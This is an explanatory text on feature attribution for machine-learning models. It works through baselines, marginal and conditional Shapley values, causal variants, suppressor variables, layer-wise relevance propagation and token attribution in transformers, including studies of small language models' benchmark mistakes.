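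One proposal is to keep only linearity and build the scores up from very simple models. The simplest is a function that equals 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The analyst first decides how to score the variables of such a function. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity then determines its scores. One natural way to score the box functions gives each variable the model's average output with that variable held at its value in the case being explained, which statisticians call partial dependence.

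Taimeskhanov and Garreau work with inputs between 0 and 1, but the same calculation with the toy model's normal variables gives (2, 0, 0) at both (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Without completeness, the second set of scores omits the interaction's contribution of 6. If we add a constant 10 to the model, the scores become (12, 10, 10), although the constant doesn't depend on any variable. Subtracting the average output fixes this, and their framework allows it.

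Other choices of boxes lead to other known scores, including the plain coefficients of a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also work out which choices would recover the variables that a linear model uses, but an analyst has to know those variables already to apply this result.

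## Choosing what replaces a missing variable

A trained model needs a value for every input. A credit model that takes income, age and debt, for example, cannot run with income left blank. Every attribution method therefore replaces the missing variable with some other value and compares the result with the original case. The Shapley values and integrated gradients calculated so far used 0, which is also each variable's average in the toy model. A different replacement can completely change the scores, even for the same model and case.

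### A single baseline

For the toy model f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 and the case (1, 2, 0), both methods gave scores of (2, 0, 0) with the baseline (0, 0, 0). We now move the baseline to (0, 0, 1).

Under Shapley's method, x1 still adds 2 in every order. Switching x2 to 2 adds 6 if x3 is still 1 and nothing if x3 is already 0, so x2's average contribution is 3. Switching x3 to 0 changes nothing if x2 is still 0 and subtracts 6 if x2 is already 2, so x3's average contribution is −3. The Shapley values are (2, 3, −3).

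For integrated gradients, the points on the line are now (α, 2α, 1 − α). The derivative with respect to x2 is 3·(1 − α), which averages 1.5, and x2 changes by 2, so its score is 3. The derivative with respect to x3 is 6α, which averages 3, and x3 changes by −1, so its score is −3. The scores are again (2, 3, −3).

The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so the scores add up to 2 either way, and checking their total can't detect that the individual scores have changed. Both sets are correct. The case has the same x3 as (0, 0, 0), so there is no change in x3 to explain. Compared with (0, 0, 1), x3 has dropped to 0, which cancels the 6 that x2 would otherwise have added.

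With either method, a variable that has the same value in the case and the baseline always gets a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model x1·x2 at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable 0.5, while (1, 0) gives x1 zero and x2 the whole output. Similarly, if the baseline is zero debt, an applicant's lack of debt gets a score of zero.

Zero is a sensible baseline when it means that something is absent. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that solve physical equations, uses zero by default because a region's score is then its contribution compared with the region being absent. Zero makes less sense for blood pressure, since no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. The mean is useful for showing how a case differs from a typical one, though an average case can also be unrealistic, such as a person with 1.7 children. *OperatorSHAP* compared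 zero with each sample's own mean on two physical problems, and the choice made no meaningful difference to how well the scores did on a test of faithfulness, so such a test may not help an analyst choose. The paper advises reporting the baseline with the scores, because two baselines can produce unrelated maps of importance.

In medicine, a more natural comparison may be the same patient without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal baseline as one that gets a neutral prediction and differs from the patient only in a minimal set of causal variables. The paper proves that integrated gradients then gives scores only to those variables. This result is limited because the choice of baseline already determines which variables can get a score. If a neutral output for the toy model is 0, we can reach it from (1, 2, 0) by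 changing only x3 from 0 to −1/3, and x3 then gets the whole score of 2. We can also reach it by changing only x1 from 1 to 0, and x1 then gets the whole score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a different problem, caused by distant baselines. SHAP and integrated gradients depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, even when the user only wants to know about small changes to the case. For example, two credit models might use only income and agree for every income above $50,000. Both output 3 at $60,000, but at zero income one outputs 0 and the other 5. With a baseline of zero, an applicant who earns $60,000 gets a score of +3 for income from the first model and −2 from the second, even though a raise would change both outputs by the same amount.

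### A sample of cases or a comparison group

Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version of integrated gradients, called expected gradients, that draws baselines from the data and averages the scores. In the toy model, the baselines (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) give the scores (2, 3, −3) and (2, −3, 3), which average to (2, 0, 0). This average does not show that x2 and x3 matter a good deal in either comparison. *FRInGe*'s own method defines the reference in terms of the model's predicted probabilities instead of choosing a reference input.

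The analyst must still decide which cases to sample. A random sample of all applicants helps explain why a prediction is above or below average. A refused applicant may care more about how she differs from people who got loans, which calls for a sample of approved applicants. If everyone in the comparison group has x3 = 1, and x1 and x2 are still independent standard normal variables, the toy model's Shapley values are (2, 3, −3) again.

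When several variables are missing at once, the analyst can take all their values from one reference case or each value from a different case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists these as separate methods, since only the first keeps the correlations among the missing variables. If x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.5, the toy model's average output would be 1.5 under the first method and 0 under the second, so the two methods would divide different totals among the variables.

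### When the variables are correlated

Marginal replacement takes the missing values from reference cases without regard to the known ones. (The name is unrelated to the marginal contributions in Shapley's formula.) Conditional replacement draws values that fit the known ones. Some papers call marginal replacement "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold".

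The difference is clearest in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f = x1, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Under both methods, the expected output is 0 when neither input is known, and x1 when x1 alone or both inputs are known. The methods differ only in the fourth coalition value, where x2 alone is known.

The methods differ when only x2 is known. Marginal replacement fills in x1 without using x2, so the expected output is still 0. Under conditional replacement, the expected value of x1 given x2 is 0.9·x2. This follows from the formula for normal variables in Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.

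There are only two orders to average:

- Marginal: x1 adds x1 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are (x1, 0).
- Conditional: x2 adds 0.9·x2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.45·x2. x1 adds x1 if it comes first and x1 − 0.9·x2 if it comes second, so it gets x1 − 0.45·x2.

| Case | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
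| (0.4, 1) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | (−0.05, 0.45) |

In the second case, the unused variable x2 ranks first, and x1, which determines the output, gets a slightly negative score. If x2 = 1 is considered first, it raises the expected output to 0.9, and x1 = 0.4 then lowers it by 0.5. If x1 is considered first, it raises the expected output by 0.4. The score of x1 is the average of −0.5 and 0.4, which is −0.05.

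Software often doesn't make this choice obvious. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, but KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey note that the fast algorithm for trees has two modes. One uses marginal replacement, and the other estimates conditional averages from how the training cases split in each tree. An analyst who reports "SHAP values" for correlated variables should therefore say which kind they are.

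### The argument for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the correct definition, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number typed into the model. Real income may be related to age and occupation, but anyone can type a different income and leave the other entries unchanged. The typed numbers cause the output, however the real quantities affect one another.

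To measure the effect of an input, we set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. This is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls an intervention, and the expected output is the marginal average. A conditional average mixes the effect of an input with the information its value gives about the other inputs. In the example above, setting x2 to 1 doesn't change the output, but observing that x2 is 1 suggests that x1 is high.

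Janzing and colleagues explain that a variable the model does not use can receive a nonzero score without violating Shapley's dummy property, because the property applies to the coalition values, not to the model. Under conditional replacement, x2 adds 0.9·x2 to the value of the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy even though the model does not use it. The analyst therefore cannot use Shapley's theorem about fair division to choose between the two methods, because it applies only once the coalition values have been chosen.

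### The argument for conditional replacement

The usual objection to marginal replacement is that it runs the model on impossible cases, like the pregnant men that shuffling produces. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) attributes this objection to Frye and co-authors, among others. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses conditional replacement to avoid such cases. They do no harm when f = x1, but a flexible model can behave erratically on combinations absent from its training data.

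Aas and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for a different reason. They treat the value of a coalition as a prediction of the model's output from the known variables. The conditional average is the best such prediction under squared error, and they regard marginal replacement as a poor estimate of it. In one simulation with ten correlated, skewed variables, marginal scores were off by 1.18 on average, compared with 0.20 for their best conditional method. The tree algorithm did no better than marginal replacement, which suggests that its conditional mode may be a poor substitute for a proper conditional estimate.

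These errors are distances from the true conditional scores. In simulations by Janzing and colleagues, marginal replacement had smaller errors, but they measured errors from the marginal score of a linear model, which is each coefficient times the variable's distance from its average. Each team used its own definition of the right answer. The experiments show how well the algorithms estimate a chosen quantity but can't show which quantity an analyst should want.

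The choice can matter in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. They added up the scores within groups of correlated variables to make them easier to interpret. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional method lowered it the most under the marginal method. Adding up the scores removes the disagreement in the two-variable example, where the pair gets 1 at (1, 1) under either method, but it did not do so in the mortgage data.

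### Estimating the conditional values

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the missing variables behave for every set of known ones. Aas and colleagues describe a way to get one from the training data:

1. Measure how far each training case is from the case being explained, using only the known variables.
2. Give closer training cases more weight.
3. Combine the known values with each training case's values for the missing variables, run the model on the results and take the weighted average.

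*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* uses a simpler version that draws the missing values from the k nearest training cases. How quickly the weights should fall with distance is a matter of judgement. If they fall fast, the average is noisy because it depends on few cases, and if they hardly fall at all, the method becomes marginal replacement. Close matches also become rare as more variables are known, so Aas and colleagues use the weighted method for up to three known variables and assume a normal distribution when more are known.

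Until recently, there was no established way to measure the uncertainty of the resulting scores. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals for a global score with conditional replacement. It reports that two existing packages, shapr and xplainfi, lacked intervals with established coverage for such scores.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and support this with one experiment for each.

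The first experiment used loan records from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicts default. Each applicant's variables were ranked by either marginal or conditional scores, then set to their averages one by one in that order, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. Some of the variables that the conditional method ranked high had little or no direct effect on the model's output, so changing them did little to lower the predicted risk. However, the test favoured the marginal method, because in a linear model a variable's marginal score is exactly how much the output would change if that variable were set to its average, which is the change the experiment made.

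The second experiment was about finding genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one variable from a correlated group. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they give some of the credit to genes that the lasso left out but that are correlated with the ones it used.

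Chen and colleagues got a similar result by training an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated variables. Marginal scores for that model also found more of the genes. Training it took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional scores. When the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing how the scores are computed.

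Conditional replacement can score a variable that is not among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a conditional score because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. The researchers suggest that an auditor could use such scores to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive variable that its designers excluded, though they concede that there are other ways to check, such as looking at the correlations directly.

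A well-chosen replacement doesn't guarantee a helpful explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight kinds of Shapley scores that differ in what replaces a missing variable. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with the scores and some without. None of the eight kinds improved the participants' performance, but seeing an explanation made them more confident. The choice of replacement also doesn't settle which of two correlated variables should rank first. In simulations from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), rankings were unstable in both SHAP modes tested, though neither was a full test of conditional replacement.

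### Using a causal diagram

Conditional replacement treats a correlation between x1 and x2 the same way whether x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1, or something else causes both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes taking these causal relationships into account. It defines a coalition's value as the model's expected output if someone intervened in the real world to set the coalition's variables to their values, which would also change whatever those variables affect.

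For f = x1 with a correlation of 0.9, the scores at (1, 1) depend on what causes the correlation. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.9, and the scores are (0.55, 0.45), as with conditional replacement. If x1 causes x2, or a third variable causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and the scores are (1, 0), as with marginal replacement. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. When x2 causes x1, all of x2's 0.45 is indirect, since the model doesn't use x2.

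Asymmetric Shapley values use the diagram differently, counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, only the order with x2 first remains. With conditional replacement, x2 adds 0.9 and x1 adds the last 0.1, so the scores are (0.1, 0.9). This gives most of the credit to the root cause, which may suit an analyst who wants to know where a difference between people began.

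*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticizes all of these methods. Marginal replacement misses a variable's indirect effects. Conditional replacement leads to what the paper calls "causal reversion", as when x2 gets credit for x1 even though x1 causes x2. Asymmetric values, which the paper groups with causal values, can make a cause's score independent of its effect's value. The paper proposes intervening on the diagram's arrows instead of its variables.

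All the causal methods need a diagram, and in the example, reversing a single arrow changes an unused variable's score from 0 to 0.45. Analysts seldom know the direction of every arrow among dozens of variables, but they can compute the scores under each plausible diagram and report how much the results differ.

### Suppressor variables

So far the disputed variable has been one that the model ignores. A model can also rely heavily on a variable that contains no information about the outcome by itself, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. For example, suppose one microphone records a speaker and the traffic outside, and a second records only the traffic. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the speech, although the traffic noise contains no information about what the speaker said.

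Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-variable version that follows Haufe and co-authors (2014). The outcome z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and η is independent noise with mean 0. The model receives two measurements:

x1 = z + η  x2 = η

The model f = x1 − x2 predicts z exactly. Its weight on x2 is as large in magnitude as its weight on x1, although x2 is pure noise and alone predicts z no better than guessing.

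When z = 1 and η = −1, we have x1 = 0, x2 = −1 and an output of 1. With marginal replacement, each score is the weight times the difference from the average. The scores are (0, 1), so the noise measurement x2 gets credit for the entire prediction. Conditional replacement reduces this credit but doesn't remove it. If the noise is normal, x1 = 0 is equally likely under either outcome, so the expected output is 0 given x1 alone. It is also 0 given x2 alone. The outcome can be determined only from both together, so they share the credit equally and the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

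Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for a more general version, in which both measurements contain noise, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best model's weight on x2 is then −c·s1/s2 times its weight on x1. Derivatives, permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP all give x2 a nonzero score when c is not zero. The weight on x2 can be more than twice the weight on x1 in size, for instance when c = 0.8, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1. Part of that difference comes from the variables' units. If the weight on x1 is set to 1, multiplying the size of each weight by its variable's standard deviation gives about 3.2 for x1 and 2.4 for x2. In this two-variable setting, the scaled value for x2 is never larger than the one for x1.

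### Whether a suppressor should get a score

Wilming and colleagues propose that a method is correct only if every variable it marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls this the statistical association property. The argument for it is that people read "important" this way. A pathologist who sees a highlighted region of a tissue image will assume that the region shows signs of disease. If the model was only using the region to correct for staining, the pathologist may form a false belief about the disease.

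The same paper adds that a high score for a sensitive attribute doesn't show that a model discriminates, because the model may be removing the attribute's influence from other variables. For example, results on an admissions test might reflect both ability and paid coaching. A model that subtracts the effect of coaching would give coaching a large weight, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model rewards applicants who can afford it.

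A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One is the covariance between a variable and the model's output. Another is the standard deviation of the model's average output given the variable, which is the square root of the unnormalized first-order Sobol index. Both use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

Defenders of marginal replacement reply that the model does use x2. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement by treating the inputs as causes of the output, and here raising x2 by 1 lowers the output by 1. If the second microphone broke, the model would start to make mistakes. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain would not learn this from a score of zero. Both sides can accept that x2 is independent of the outcome and that the model needs it, so their disagreement is about what "important" should mean.

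The association test can also fail when variables interact. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the outcome, so by this test no method could correctly score either flip as important, even though together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear case and that settings with interactions need a clearer definition of importance.

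How often suppressors distort explanations in practice is unclear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but says that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. An analyst can look for suppressors by listing each variable's association with the outcome beside its relevance score. A variable with a high score and almost no association is probably a suppressor or part of an interaction, and shouldn't be described as standalone evidence for the outcome.

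### Which replacement to use

The right replacement depends on what the analyst wants to know.

| Question | What replaces a missing variable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How does this case differ from one particular case? | That case's values | A variable with the same value in both gets 0 |
| Why is this prediction above or below average? | Values from a sample of the population (marginal) | Correlated variables lead to impossible cases |
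| Why did the model refuse this applicant and approve others? | Values from approved applicants (marginal) | The scores depend on who is in the group |
| What small change would have led to a neutral prediction? | Values from a similar case with a neutral prediction | Several such cases may exist, with different scores |
| Which inputs affect this output directly? | Values that ignore the known variables (marginal) | A suppressor can look like evidence for the outcome |
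| What does each value reveal about the prediction, including through other variables? | Values that fit the known variables (conditional) | An unused variable can rank first |
| How would changing a variable in the real world affect the prediction? | Values that follow from a causal diagram | A wrong arrow gives wrong scores |
| Which variables are associated with the outcome by themselves? | None; measure the association directly | Variables that matter only in combination can get 0 |

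## Scoring pixels and words

Variables such as income and blood pressure mean something individually, and a list of a dozen is short enough to read. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 variables, and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. A prompt for a language model can contain thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the methods described so far also work for such inputs, but the analyst must first decide what counts as one variable and often needs a faster way to compute the scores.

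### Choosing the unit

In an image, the unit can be a pixel, a square patch or a whole object. In text, it can be a token, a sentence or a document that a search system retrieved. Larger units give a less detailed explanation and can change the scores.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains all three words of "worth every penny" and 0 otherwise. When a review with all three words is compared with a reference review that has none of them, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst instead treats "every penny" as one unit, the score of "worth" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and "every penny" gets the other 1/2, although the model and the review are the same.

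The unit matters even more for scores based on removal, because small units can make redundant evidence look irrelevant. If a review says "excellent" in two sentences and one occurrence is enough for the model's prediction, removing either sentence alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the prediction. Covering one pixel of a dog's ear has little effect because the neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, while covering the whole head may change the predicted class.

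Another option is to score small units and add up the results. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) adds the scores of a pixel's red, green and blue values to get one score per pixel. It also describes a study that added up the scores inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a model relied on the background. But positive and negative scores can cancel when added, and the sum can differ from the score of the larger unit. In the review example, the scores of "every" and "penny" add up to 2/3, but the phrase scored as one unit gets 1/2. Analysts should report which calculation they used.

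### More of a car, or a car at all

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and decomposition with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity shows what would make an image look more or less like a car to the network, while decomposition divides the network's output among the pixels to show what makes the image look like a car.

Sensitivity analysis and decomposition can highlight different parts of a picture. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise its score, so sensitivity is high there, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A decomposition highlights the red comb and wattle. In a photograph of a scooter from *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance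 Propagation* (2016), sensitivity is high even on the empty street.

Samek and colleagues found a similar difference in text. In a document that a network had correctly classified as medical, both methods highlighted words such as "sickness" and "discomfort". Only the decomposition showed that "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against the medical class, because the sensitivity scores used the size of each slope and ignored its sign.

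They also compared the methods on 5,040 photographs by replacing small patches with random values, starting with the patches that scored highest. The class score fell faster when they used the decomposition to choose the patches. This supports using decomposition to find the evidence for a prediction. Replacing a patch with random values is a large change, so the result doesn't show that slopes are wrong about the effects of small changes.

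### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The decomposition in these examples is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and co-authors introduced in 2015. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's weighted sum. The basic rule is:

R_j = Σ_k [ x_j·w_jk / (Σ_i x_i·w_ik + ε) ] · R_k

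Here x_j is the value of input j, w_jk is its weight in neuron k, and R_k is the relevance already assigned to that neuron. The outer sum adds up the relevance that input j receives from all the neurons it feeds into. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1) and a relevance of 1. The inputs contribute 1·3 = 3 and 2·(−1) = −2, which add up to 1. With ε = 0, the inputs get relevances of 3/1 = 3 and −2/1 = −2, which still add up to 1. With ε = 1, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so they get 1.5 and −1. These add up to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half the relevance.

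The constant ε is useful when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If they were 2.01 and −2, the basic rule would turn a relevance of 1 into scores of 201 and −200. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.000001 as a typical value of ε, which prevents division by zero but would barely change those scores.

Another family of rules divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. The parameter α sets how much relevance goes to the positive contributions, and β = α − 1 sets how much the negative ones subtract. The table applies these rules to the same neuron.

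| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, ε = 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Stabilised, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well for one image network, while α = 1 was more stable for a deeper one. They suggest trying several rules and keeping the one that does best in a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels. An LRP score is incomplete without its rule, since the second input above can score anywhere from −2 to 0 depending on the rule.

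As with a baseline of zero, an input of 0 gets no relevance under any of these rules. This can be a problem when a low value decides the prediction. In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes simulated data in which the class depended, apart from some noise, only on whether the first variable was above 0.5. LRP with α = 1 struggled to identify that variable in datasets of 6, 12 and 30 variables, while scores from random forests ranked it highly. This is probably partly because values near 0 determined the class in about half the cases but received little relevance. The same problem could affect black pixels that form part of a shape.

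### Other heat maps for images

Researchers usually display pixel scores as a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image. Maps made from slopes tend to be noisy, because the slopes of a network can change abruptly between nearly identical images. Montavon and colleagues use the function max(x1, x2) as a simple example. Its slopes are (1, 0) when x1 is slightly larger and (0, 1) when x2 is slightly larger, although the output barely changes between the two cases.

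SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients for many copies of the image, each with small random amounts added. Near x1 = x2 in the example, the average is close to (0.5, 0.5). With 50 noisy copies, the method takes 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where each feature map shows how strongly one learned pattern appears in each region of the image. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result shows which regions support the class, but only coarsely. If the layer is a 7 by 7 grid, each score covers about 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

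Occlusion covers one patch at a time, for example with grey, and records how far the class score falls. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels would require 196 runs for the same image, plus one for the original. The method doesn't need the network's weights, but it can miss patches that matter only in combination, such as two eyes when either one is enough to identify a face.

Sobol indices can detect such combinations. The analyst divides the image into regions, fades each region by a random amount, and computes how much of the variance in the class score comes from each region. An 11 by 11 grid has 121 regions, and 32 random draws per sample require 32·(121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the model. The analyst chooses the fading amounts independently, so the variance splits properly even though neighbouring regions look alike. But the indices describe the model's response to faded images and don't show whether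 a region raises or lowers the score.

### Scoring the tokens in a prompt

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The analyst therefore has to choose which output token to explain. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as those of a wrong answer and the right one, often helps because evidence that raises both equally cancels out.

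The model represents each input token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient contains a slope for each number. One way to get a single score per token is to take the norm of the slopes (the square root of the sum of their squares), which measures sensitivity and is never negative. Another is to multiply each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and add the products, which gives a contribution that can be positive or negative.

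Neither is reliable in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers* that the gradient describes a transformer only locally and doesn't reliably identify what each input contributed. The two main causes they name are attention, which combines information from different tokens, and layer normalisation, which repeatedly rescales the numbers inside the network.

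A small function shows the problem with rescaling. Let f = x1/√(x1² + x2²), with x1 = 3 and x2 = 4, so the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. The sum is 0 at every point because multiplying both inputs by the same positive number doesn't change the output. If we treat the divisor as a fixed 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which do add up to the output. But this ignores that raising x2 increases the divisor and so lowers the output.

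The most direct alternative, called leave-one-out, is to remove one token at a time and measure how the output changes. It takes one model run per token plus one for the full text, so a prompt of 12,000 tokens needs 12,001 runs. The shortened text may also be ungrammatical or unlike anything in the training data.

### Attention weights

When a transformer updates its representation of one token, it takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. These attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made scores for each token's importance.

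Attention weights leave out the values being averaged. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the average, so the token with a tenth of the attention contributes more than five times as much as the other. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention weights aren't specific to an output. In a classifier, the same weights would have to explain both the "positive" and "negative" scores. The weights also leave out the rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers, where researchers have found stored factual knowledge.

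*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute over attention weights. Jain and Wallace challenged them as faithful explanations in 2019, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with conditions under which they can be informative. The paper also cites experiments in which transformers still performed surprisingly well after fixed patterns replaced their learned attention, which suggests that much of their performance depends on other parts of the network.

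Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input. A study by You and colleagues compared it with leave-one-out on BERT, an older 12-layer language model they had trained to classify film reviews. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.08 on a dataset of short reviews and 0.04 on longer ones. Researchers can still use attention weights to study how information moves between tokens, but the weights are a poor substitute for testing what happens when a token is removed.

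### Relevance propagation through attention

Extending LRP to transformers requires a rule for attention, which multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants and send relevance only through the values. Achtibat and colleagues object that this ignores how the model computed those weights. Their AttnLRP method divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and uses a linear approximation to pass relevance back through the step that produced the attention weights.

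For the toy model f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 at (1, 2, 1), the two terms contribute 2 and 6. Equal division splits the 6 between x2 and x3, giving scores of (2, 3, 3), the same as the Shapley values. AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, however many tokens there are. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tested on two language models, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and on an image transformer.

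With three factors, however, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. In an example from You and colleagues, the function is x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, the rule gives 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 gets the 12. Both networks compute the same function but get different scores, which violates the axiom that two networks with the same outputs should get the same scores. Leave-one-out gives each variable 24 in both networks, since setting any of them to 0 makes the output 0.

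You et al. found the same problem in a small attention network trained on handwritten digits. They computed the same function with two orders of multiplication, and the AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. They used a simplified form of attention in which both orders are possible, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary transformers.

They also compared both versions of LRP with leave-one-out on BERT. On the short reviews, the version that holds attention weights constant had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both sets of reviews.

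Scores can correlate poorly with leave-one-out without being wrong, because leave-one-out misses repeated clues and gives full credit to every word of a phrase that works only as a whole. On the short reviews, AttnLRP did slightly better than the constant-weight version in a test that removed many tokens in order of their scores. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of deleting one word should check a sample of the scores by deleting those words one at a time.

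The LRP rules for transformers are still changing. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied them only inside the attention blocks. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions lose some relevance because they leave out positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order.

### Tracing the mistakes of language models

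Researchers have mostly tried these methods on short or artificial prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits.

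| Benchmark | Task | Average input tokens | Mistakes | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks for AI agents | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

In one case, the instructions banned commas, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked a comma above "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma. Its relevance score clearly showed this effect in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller one. Giving too little weight to relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

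In three of the benchmarks, the researchers could identify a pattern for most of the analysed mistakes from the token scores alone. They could not explain many of the mathematical mistakes, even after tracing relevance between layers. One model, for instance, chose the wrong digit after estimating 1.0175 to the power of 20, and scores for the tokens in the prompt don't show how it did the calculation.

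Masking the highest-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. This is good evidence that those tokens affected the choice, although a model can stop giving a wrong answer without giving the right one. The results cover only about 196 of the 926 mistakes, because the rest had no usable pair of tokens. Mistakes that build up over several steps of reasoning are probably underrepresented. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the patterns may differ in larger ones.

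### Passages and combinations of words

Someone who asks a language model about a set of documents may want to know which passages the answer came from. Removing one passage at a time fails if two passages contain the same fact. A better method is to remove random subsets of passages and fit a linear model to the probability of the original answer, much as LIME does.

For example, suppose passages A and B both state the answer, C is irrelevant, and the model gives the answer if its input includes A or B. Leave-one-out gives all three passages a score of 0. With A present, the model always gives the answer. Without A, it does so only when B is present, which is half the time. The fitted coefficients of A and B are therefore both 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and C's is 0.

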